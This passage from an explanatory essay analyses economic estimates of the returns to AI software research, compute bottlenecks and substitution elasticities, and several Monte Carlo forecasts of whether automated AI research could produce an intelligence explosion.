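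The estimates also measure different things. The heart-attack trials all tested the same kind of treatment for the same purpose, while each of these fields has its own r. A high estimate for SAT solvers is some evidence that software research tends to have high returns, but applying that to AI requires a further inference. Combining the estimates requires an estimate of how much r varies between fields, and four fields are too few to measure this well.

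Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four because chess has the best data. It still finds it "very plausible" that returns to software research exceed one, but doesn't think the evidence for a software singularity is strong. Eth and Davidson are more confident, though they use much the same estimates. They write that the empirical evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both are compatible with a probability above one-half that returns exceed one. They differ largely because Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upward, and no interval reflects those adjustments.

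### Averaging over the possible values of r

The probability that r exceeds one is still an incomplete summary, because it counts an r of 1.01 the same as an r of 2. Suppose someone reduced the standard error of the weak 1.07 estimate from 0.5 to 0.05. With a flat prior, the probability that r is above one would rise from 56% to 92%. But the probability that r is above 1.4, where progress speeds up dramatically within ten doublings, would fall from 25% to almost zero.

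Replacing the distribution with its average also loses information. Suppose, for example, that r is equally likely to be 0.7, 1.0 or 1.4, and λ is 1. By the growth formula, progress after ten doublings of software efficiency is 2^(10(1 − 1/r)) times as fast as at the start.

| r | Speed after ten doublings | Time taken by ten doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 53 |
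| 1.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Average of the three outcomes | 2.8 | 23 |
| Outcome at the average r (1.03) | 1.25 | 9.1 |

The average speed is 2.8 times the starting speed. Averaging r first and then applying the formula would give 1.25 times. The results differ because a low r can reduce the speed no further than zero, while a high r can multiply it many times over. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which says that when a curve bends upward, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average input.

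A forecast that uses only a central value near one therefore leaves out most of the reason for concern. In this example, the whole rise in average speed comes from the one case in three where r is 1.4.

Measured by the average time to complete ten doublings, however, uncertainty makes progress slower. That average is 23 times the length of the first doubling, compared with 9.1 times at the average r, because the case with an r of 0.7 takes so long. This average and the earlier one are both correct, but each is dominated by a different extreme, so the earlier average does not show that uncertainty makes progress faster in general.

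Averaging the three cases at a given date is worse still. If r is 1.4, progress diverges after 5.6 times the length of the first doubling. From then on, the average level of software is infinite whatever happens in the other two cases, even if the probability of 1.4 is one in a thousand rather than one in three. This infinite average is an artefact, because the model must fail before software reaches infinity.

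The median is better behaved, but in this example it is just the outcome for an r of 1 and doesn't reflect the other two outcomes. The share of cases in which a stated event happens by a stated date, such as progress becoming five times as fast within three years, avoids both problems. Calculating it requires the full distribution of r, as well as λ and the length of the first doubling.

### How precise an estimate would have to be

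Better data could in principle show whether r is above or below one, but the closer the true value is to one, the more precise the data must be. Suppose the logarithm of an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.44, so that a typical error is a factor of about 1.55 in either direction. With a central value of 1.07, the 95% interval then runs from 0.45 to 2.5. This standard deviation is in line with current estimates, since the 90% ranges of Erdil and colleagues imply about 0.33 for computer vision and 0.77 for linear programming.

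If the estimate is centred on the true value of r, the interval excludes one when the standard deviation is smaller than log(r)/1.96.

| True value of r | Logarithm | Largest standard deviation that excludes one | Reduction needed from 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 13-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.207 | 2-fold |

When errors are independent, they shrink with the square root of the amount of data. A 13-fold reduction takes about 160 times as much data, while the reduction needed at 1.5 takes only four or five times as much.

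Even then, the interval would exclude one only half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. For an 80% chance of excluding one, the error has to shrink 18-fold if r is 1.07, which takes more than 300 times today's data, and threefold if r is 1.5, which takes about nine times today's data. By the same kind of calculation, the trial that enrolled only 100 patients needed 1,800.

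The computer vision record covers ten years, so no one can collect 300 times as much data on it. The extra data would have to come from other fields, where r may be different. If r for chess is 0.825, by contrast, excluding r = 1 from the interval would take about three times as much data, or nearly six times as much for an 80% chance of success.

To distinguish an r of 1.07 from 1, an analyst would also need to keep the total error in the ratio of the two growth rates to about 3.5%. The two figures for the growth of laboratory staff, 0.85 and 0.88 log points a year, differ by that much, and using staff across the whole sector instead changes r by a factor of four. More data of the same kind would not reduce these differences.

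When r is that close to 1, finding out which side it is on may not be worth trying, since the answer makes little difference for some time. A planner has more to gain from ruling out high values. If the central estimate stays at 1.07, excluding 1.5 requires reducing the error by a factor of 2.6, which takes about seven times as much data. That is an ambitious but realistic research goal, and achieving it would change what people should expect over the next several doublings.

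### Errors outside the interval

All these calculations assume the standard error is correct. Amrhein and Greenland warn that an interval depends on every assumption behind it and can seriously understate the uncertainty when those assumptions are questionable. In a second article from 2022, they argue that assumptions are almost always violated to some degree, so nobody can realistically claim that a 95% interval covers the true effect 95% of the time. They would use an interval only to convey how much random noise an estimate contains.

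An analyst can widen the interval to allow for known sources of error in the data. For chess, suppose that the conversion from playing strength to computing time is typically off by about 20%, which is enough to raise r to 1. On a logarithmic scale, this error and the statistical error each have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Because they are independent, they combine to √(0.18² + 0.18²) = 0.26. The 95% interval widens to 0.50 to 1.37, and the probability that r exceeds one rises from 14.5% to 23%.

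Allowing for a wrong model is harder. The analyst could fit several models and see how much r changes, as Erdil and colleagues did when they found that the way a model describes randomness affects the estimate. But if every model uses the Jones law, comparing them can't show what happens if that law is wrong, for instance because research advances through a few unpredictable breakthroughs or because r drifts over time.

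Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only past returns. All the software progress used to estimate r so far came from human researchers, and AI systems may be better or worse than people at finding new ideas. Returns may also fall once computing power stops growing or software nears its limits.

This limits what researchers can learn from historical data. Suppose they knew that r for past AI research was exactly 1.07. If the future r typically differs from the past one by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, a 95% range for the future r would still run from about 0.7 to 1.6. The range would exclude one only if the past r were above about 1.5, no matter how much historical data they had.

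## How the need for computing power moves the threshold

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas for improving AI. They train one model with a proposed change and one without it, then compare the two. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. It is distinct from inference compute, which runs trained models and would run any AI systems that do research.

Most estimates of r for AI cover years in which research staff and the computing power used for experiments both grew quickly. Dividing software progress by staff growth alone therefore credits staff with progress that also required more computing power. This matters because a software intelligence explosion is defined as happening on a fixed stock of computers.

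### Ho and Whitfill's correction

Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort already corrects for this. It gives about two thirds of the weight to computing, which grew by 1.3 log points a year, and a third to staff, which grew by 0.85, and it makes r about 0.96. With staff as the only input, the same software progress of 1.1 log points a year would make r 1.29. The weighting follows from a formula that combines experiment compute, K, and research labour, L:

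E = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

This is called the Cobb–Douglas form. When compute rises by 1%, effort rises by ε (epsilon) percent. The weight ε is about two thirds here.

Counting compute as an input lowers r by only a quarter, but holding the stock of computers (K) fixed has a much larger effect. If AI systems do all the research, AI labour (L) rises in proportion to software efficiency (A), but total effort (E) rises only with A^(1/3) because K stays the same. Doubling software efficiency then doubles AI labour but raises total effort by just 26%. Progress therefore speeds up only if r/3 is above one, which means r must be above three. With r at 0.96, r/3 is 0.32, far below one.

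Comparing 0.96 with three is the same test as comparing 0.32 with one. The simplest model would compare 0.96 with one, which wrongly makes the outcome look close. Dividing by three also reduces Ho and Whitfill's two estimates based on counts of papers from 1.89 and 1.26 to 0.63 and 0.42. Only the very top of the 90% interval for language models, at 3.21, is above the threshold of three.

With these values and a λ of 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. A sudden tenfold increase in research labour makes progress only 2.2 times as fast, and that gain wears off after about one and a half doublings.

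The weight on compute is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a 59% share. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves about two thirds for everything else.

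If companies misjudge the most productive mix of researchers and computers, their spending reflects their beliefs about the value of each rather than the true ε. Another way to estimate ε is to ask researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of their compute. An answer of 2.5 times slower implies an ε of 0.4 if λ is 1. The table shows how much the threshold depends on the choice of ε.

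| Weight on compute (ε) | Growth of effort | r | Threshold for r | r divided by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (staff only) | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.23 |

The value of r hardly changes once compute has a substantial weight, but the threshold more than doubles between the second row and the last. With these growth rates, progress would speed up only if ε were below about 0.16. Even if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, ε would have to be below 0.53.

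### When labour cannot replace compute

In the Cobb–Douglas form, extra labour always helps by the same percentage, however few computers there are to go round. A more general formula lets the inputs be harder or easier to substitute:

E = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here, *a* is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above one, ρ (rho) is positive, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and the scarcer input limits the total. When σ equals one, the function takes the Cobb–Douglas form.

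K and L can be measured in units that make both equal to 1 today. If K stays at 1 while L grows forever, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and effort approaches a^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = 0.5), that ceiling is 32 times today's effort if ρ is −0.2 and 5.7 times if ρ is −0.4. If λ is 1, progress can therefore never be more than about 30 and 6 times as fast as today, respectively, whatever the value of r. It will usually be slower than that, because the ceiling on effort is fixed while ideas get harder to find. Giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the two ceilings to 7.6 and 2.8 times today's effort.

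The table shows how effort responds to more labour with equal weights and fixed compute. The last column uses an estimate of σ for AI companies.

| Research labour | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

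The columns differ by less than a factor of two when labour grows tenfold, but they differ enormously when it grows a millionfold. The effect of ordinary changes in staffing is therefore weak evidence about a world with millions of AI researchers.

The threshold for r also changes as labour grows. At any moment it equals one divided by the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. If ρ is −0.2 and the weights are equal, the threshold starts at 2, reaches 5 once labour has grown a thousandfold, and reaches 17 after a millionfold increase. Even an r of 5, the value for computer chips, would then produce acceleration only until labour had grown about a thousandfold. If σ is 2.58 instead, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.2 after the first tenfold increase in labour and then approaches one.

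When σ is below one, no value of r is high enough for lasting acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu find one exception, a negative β, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. But a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

Research tasks that AI can't yet do can limit progress in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models that limit but leaves out the bottleneck from experiment compute.

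### An estimate from what companies bought

Discussions of this bottleneck used to rely mainly on a 2014 estimate of σ for manufacturing plants by the economists Oberfield and Raval. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices.

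The method relies on how a cost-conscious company reacts to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, the company will buy more computing per researcher, and the increase will be larger if one can easily replace the other. In the formula above, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per researcher by σ percent. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per researcher rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

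Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, so that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more computing power, so its price rises even while computing gets cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is compatible with a σ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

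Allowing for errors in the data raises the two standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42, which gives 95% intervals of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. Unlike most intervals for r, both exclude one, but the first is entirely above one and the second entirely below it. Each regression alone would therefore give a statistically significant answer to whether compute is a bottleneck, but the two answers contradict each other. The choice of model matters far more than the statistical error, and standard errors based on only four companies are unreliable.

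The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of experiment compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio varied, this could bias both results, though a constant error would not. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. This suggests a very different split, though the two figures may define research differently.

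The constant ratio is a particular problem for the estimate of −0.10. Experiment compute in the data is training compute divided by three, and the second regression also controls for training compute, so training compute appears on both sides and cancels out. The estimate therefore reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

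They also suggest a reason to doubt the higher estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, controlling for training compute should not change the result, yet it changes it completely. But experiment compute was constructed from training compute, so a large change is not surprising, and this argument is only weak evidence against the higher estimate.

The higher estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the latter result qualitatively similar, although it is below one. In practice the difference may be small, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's effort. Accounting for better software could lower the estimate further. If better software lets researchers run more experiments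 on the same chips, the price of useful compute fell faster than rental prices did, so the same shift toward compute implies a smaller σ.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive, which seems right. The study shows which assumption the answer depends on, but it can't show whether σ is above or below one.

### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

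Tom Davidson expects compute to hold research back much less than Ho and Whitfill's correction implies. He multiplies by 0.75 to account for compute no longer growing, which corresponds to an ε of a quarter rather than their two thirds. If he multiplied by a third, his final value of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5 at most.

His main argument is that companies can't run many more experiments at the scale of a leading model than they could before. Suppose that only such experiments matter and that their number has stayed constant. Then all the growth in research effort came from staff:

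growth of effort = 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.28 log points a year

That makes r about 3.9, which is above the threshold of three. Past progress would then be a good guide to a future in which labour grows but the number of experiments doesn't.

The conclusion holds only if smaller experiments contributed very little. Davidson concedes that they may have contributed more, because an experiment the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could still be useful today, and companies can now run many more of them. If the number of useful experiments grew by more than about 13% a year, r would be below the threshold again. Computing power grew almost fourfold a year, so even a modest contribution from small experiments could be enough to bring r below the threshold.

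The same assumption can also support the opposite conclusion. If researchers depend on experiments at the largest scale, labour may be a poor substitute for those experiments. σ would then be low, and progress would have a ceiling however high r is.

Davidson also counts each doubling of software efficiency as two doublings of AI labour, because AI researchers become more capable as well as more numerous. With an ε of two thirds, this halves the threshold from 3 to 1.5, which is still above 0.96. If σ is below one, more capable researchers don't raise the ceiling if they only do the work of several ordinary ones. They can raise it if they choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, because both have the same effect as more compute. Companies can't hire people who think a hundred times as fast as anyone alive, so we can learn little from past spending about how far such abilities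 could replace computers.

Better software might also remove the bottleneck by reducing the computing power that experiments need. If software efficiency doubles, a company can train a model of a given capability with half the computing power. The same computers could then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort would also double, and the threshold would return to one for any value of σ. This requires companies to keep testing models of the same capability. If they always experiment close to the frontier, their test models become more capable as software improves, and the number of experiments stays the same. It also requires the computing power needed per experiment to fall as quickly as the computing power needed to run each AI researcher. If it falls more slowly and σ is below one, experiments still become the bottleneck.

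Davidson raises a further objection to his own view, which is that the weight on compute may rise as labour becomes abundant. If researchers could think ten billion times faster, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results, and even more thinking would add almost nothing. Research behaves this way when σ is below one. A weight of a quarter might therefore be right when AI first automates research but much too low later.

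### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Larger computers may also have helped software progress by making certain discoveries more valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements account for the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Epoch AI researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers trained small language models with and without individual improvements, such as a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). Most of these changes reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other studies' estimates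 for untested changes still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

The missing gains appear to come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. In the experiments, replacing an LSTM with a transformer cut the computing needed about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching to an early transformer would cut the computing needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes make up 88%, measured in doublings, of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers account for. For small training runs, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

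This affects how to interpret the growth rate in an estimate of r. Suppose researchers discover the transformer and then nothing else, while their computing power keeps growing. Their software will appear to improve every year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The measured improvement will stop when computing power stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models built on the same improved type of transformer. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a standard transformer.

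Davidson cuts r by nearly half for the case where hardware stops growing, which is meant to remove such gains. Gundlach and colleagues offer more direct evidence for this cut than the two halving times he compared. But their results don't establish how large the cut should be, because their largest models had only 29 million parameters and the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in training data.

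Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better software helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, capability stops rising soon after compute does, however quickly AI researchers improve the software.

But they also offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because those were the methods they were looking for. While computing was growing quickly, a method for next year's larger machines was worth more than one that got the most out of last year's. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more computing than they would ever have, and they couldn't have tested them. With a fixed stock of computers, AI researchers would have good reason to look for methods that make better use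 of it.

This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that future progress at a fixed scale could be faster than past progress at small scales. Academic researchers have always had limited computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and small models still improved fairly slowly. That is some evidence that such methods are hard to find, although universities have far fewer researchers working on the problem than an automated laboratory would.

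### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Ho and Whitfill think that existing data can reveal little more, so they propose new experiments. In one, researchers would train models with old and new methods on both old and new data to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though AI systems might learn to produce and filter data themselves.

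Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Historically, companies with more computers also had more and perhaps better researchers. Random budgets would remove that correlation and isolate the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, and using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

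The managers' answers could help determine ε and λ, but not σ. With equal weights and a λ of 1, doubling the staff makes progress 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1 and 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.71, a difference no manager could notice. With a hundred times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if σ is 1 and 3.9 times as fast if σ is 0.71, a difference a small trial might detect. An experiment on substitution should therefore test extreme ratios of labour to compute, and AI labour makes such tests much cheaper.

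Ho and Whitfill would also test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's version with raw compute is more accurate. If they often don't, the number of frontier-scale experiments is the better measure. Testing this at the frontier takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do it.

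## Three forecasts that carry the uncertainty through

How fast AI progress could become depends on r and other inputs. Forecasters can carry the uncertainty about r through to a forecast of that speed with a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range for every input, draw one value at random from each range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an event happens then reflects the uncertainty in all the inputs.

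Two of the forecasts below work this way. The third uses a single best value for each input and checks whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Each starts from a different situation and is about a different event, so the results can't be compared directly.

| Forecast | Share of AI research done by AI | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | all of it | at least three years of AI progress within one year | about 60% of draws |
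| Davidson and Houlden | all of it | at least ten years of AI progress within one year | about 20% of draws |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | a growing share, but never all | acceleration that continues indefinitely | 49% of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues | as much as in 2025 and 2026 | self-sustaining acceleration now | loop at 0.56 of the required strength |

### Full automation

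Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, begins when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of computers then stays the same, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Eth and Davidson had already argued that progress could keep speeding up under these conditions. Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how fast it would get and when it would stop.

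Their model follows software one doubling at a time:

length of next doubling = length of this doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent p measures how strongly extra AI labour raises the speed of progress when the supply of computers is fixed. It equals λ times the weight on labour, and its central value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Because r also refers to labour alone, its threshold is one. The value of r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software.

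Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. One year of AI progress at the recent pace therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The table lists the inputs they draw at random. Its last two columns, calculated from their equations, show the first year's AI progress when one input is at the bottom or top of its range and the others are at their medians. With every input at its median, the first year brings 4.4 years of progress.

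| Input | Range | Median | First-year progress at the bottom of the range | First-year progress at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

In the median case, the feedback loop adds little. Even without it, a constant eightfold speed-up would deliver four years of progress in the first year. The loop makes progress about a third faster over the first four and a half months. By then r has fallen to one, and progress starts to slow down. The second year brings only about 1.4 years of progress.

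The simulation produces at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of draws. This is close to the 58% of draws in which r starts above one, but either can happen without the other. If r is 0.8 and the initial speed-up is 32, progress slows from the start but still covers three years' worth in about seven months. If r is 1.2 and the initial speed-up is 2, progress accelerates for a while, but the first year produces little more than a year's worth.

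Ten years of progress within one year is harder to reach and occurs in 18% of draws. In 40% of draws, software hits its limits before it has advanced that far. In the rest, r usually has to start well above one to get there, because it falls steadily as software improves. Three years of progress occurs within four months in 41% of draws, and ten years of progress does in 12%. Davidson and Houlden round all these figures to one significant digit and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

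#### The initial speed-up

The result for three years of progress depends heavily on how much a 900-fold increase in labour speeds up software progress at the start. No company has ever seen a change of that size, so Davidson and Houlden combine several kinds of indirect evidence. A survey of five AI researchers implies a speed-up of 10 times when it asks about the total, and 28 times when it asks about separate sources of speed and combines the answers. Researchers' guesses about how much they would lose with a tenth of their computing power lead to an estimate of 21. A simple formula gives

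30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

where the first factor is for 30 times as many researchers and the second for thinking 30 times as fast. The exponents differ because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, while one person who thinks faster does not.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy improvements before full automation. A median of 15 would raise first-year progress from 4.4 to about 5.8 years if the other inputs stayed at their medians.

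They also draw the speed-up and r independently, although both depend on how heavily research relies on experiments. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, a huge increase in labour gives only a small initial boost, and r is also low when computers are held fixed. Linking them would produce more draws in which little happens and more in which progress is extremely fast.

#### The limits of software

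The weakest input to the forecast of ten years of progress is the distance to the limits of software, which Davidson and Houlden single out as a massive uncertainty. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this figure to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

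Learning can also improve beyond the human level, so they list ways this could happen and guess a factor of improvement for each. For example, better teaching material might be worth 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the physical constraints of the brain 3 to 100 times. Multiplying the low guesses gives about 10^4, and multiplying the high guesses gives 10^14, which they cut to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Including the room for improvement below human level brings the total to 10^6 to 10^16.

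These numbers are extraordinary by historical standards. The largest documented gain Davidson and Houlden mention is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. The assumption that r declines evenly is also a guess, and they say r could instead fall much sooner or stay high until software is very close to the limit.

The ten-year result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. In one of their variants, the simulation starts before full automation and AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. Because software is less advanced at that point, they raise the median of r to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits to 14 years. The share of draws with three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the share with ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. A variant that allows time to retrain each new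 model changes both shares by only a percentage point or two.

### Partial automation

AI could speed up research long before full automation, which may be years away. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models this situation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, AI systems can do only some of the many tasks that make up AI research. The share they can do grows as software improves but never reaches 100%.

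In this model, better software helps in two ways. Higher efficiency lets the same computers do more work on tasks AI can already do, and higher capability lets AI do new tasks. Doing an old task better counts as efficiency.

Neither kind of improvement is enough without the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli's central value for σ, the ease with which work on one task can replace work on another, is 0.61. At that value, if people must do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to only about six times what the human researchers would produce alone. If they must do a tenth, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the limit rises, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

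Lasting acceleration therefore requires two returns to exceed one. The efficiency return is the familiar ratio of growth rates:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return measures how many times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

#### Measuring capability by task length

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which the best AI systems succeed half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.

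Converting a longer horizon into a share of tasks requires knowing how much research work consists of long tasks. He assumes that, beyond four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k). His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The capability return is then

(k × software share × growth of horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

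The estimate of k relies on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The capability return is still about 1.4 if either k is 0.52 or σ is zero, with everything else unchanged. If both are that low, it falls below one, to 0.54.

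#### Why both conditions hold less often than either

Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from these ranges:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, log points a year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research effort, log points a year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of time horizon, log points a year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
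| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The simulation gave these results:

| Return | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below 3.5 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. For example, σ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.83, so its average is 0.415, below its central value of 0.61.

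Both returns exceed one in 49% of draws. This is lower than the 56% that meet the efficiency condition because 7% of all draws meet that condition but fail the capability condition. Another 37% fail only on efficiency, and 7% fail on both. If the two returns were independent, both would exceed one in 0.56 × 0.85 = 48% of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because both returns have the growth of research effort in the denominator, so slow growth in effort raises both.

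The inputs are probably more closely related than the simulation assumes. For instance, faster software progress would tend to raise both efficiency and the time horizon, but Tadepalli draws them separately. This can't change the joint share much. The two returns exceed one in 56% and 85% of draws, so the share in which both do must lie between 41% and 56%, however strongly they are related.

A bigger problem, as Tadepalli stresses, is that the model leaves out computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's weights imply a threshold of three for the efficiency return, and only about 1% of Tadepalli's draws reach it. The model also leaves out AI systems that eventually do all research tasks, or that judge better than any person which ideas are worth pursuing, and these would make acceleration more likely. Tadepalli says that 49% describes ranges he chose to span the published evidence,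 so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

He also considers what a government could do to prevent an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so he suggests slowing efficiency progress first. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would bring it down to one. But if the true return were at the top of its interval, the reduction would have to be 60%.

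### Which input matters most

Tadepalli calculated that learning how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. He used a Sobol sensitivity analysis, which measures uncertainty as variance. Each draw counts as 1 if it produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. If a share q of the draws produce one, the variance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. Knowing the growth rate usually moves q closer to 0 or 1, which reduces the variance. The 45% is the average reduction over all the growth rates efficiency might have.

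Learning how fast efficiency grows would reduce the uncertainty far more at some growth rates than at others. In the simulation, research effort grows by between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year. If efficiency grew more slowly than 0.64, the efficiency return would be below one in every draw and an explosion would be impossible. If efficiency grew faster than 1.15, that return would always exceed one, and the share of draws with an explosion would rise to about 85%, because only the capability condition could fail. About 18% of the efficiency draws fall below this range and 29% above it. A rate within the range could leave people about as uncertain as before. At 0.86, for example, the share of explosions would still be about 45%.

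Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 31% disappears only when efficiency and the other inputs are both known, because the outcome depends on how they compare. For example, a growth rate of 0.9 is fast enough if research effort grows by 0.8 but too slow if it grows by 1.

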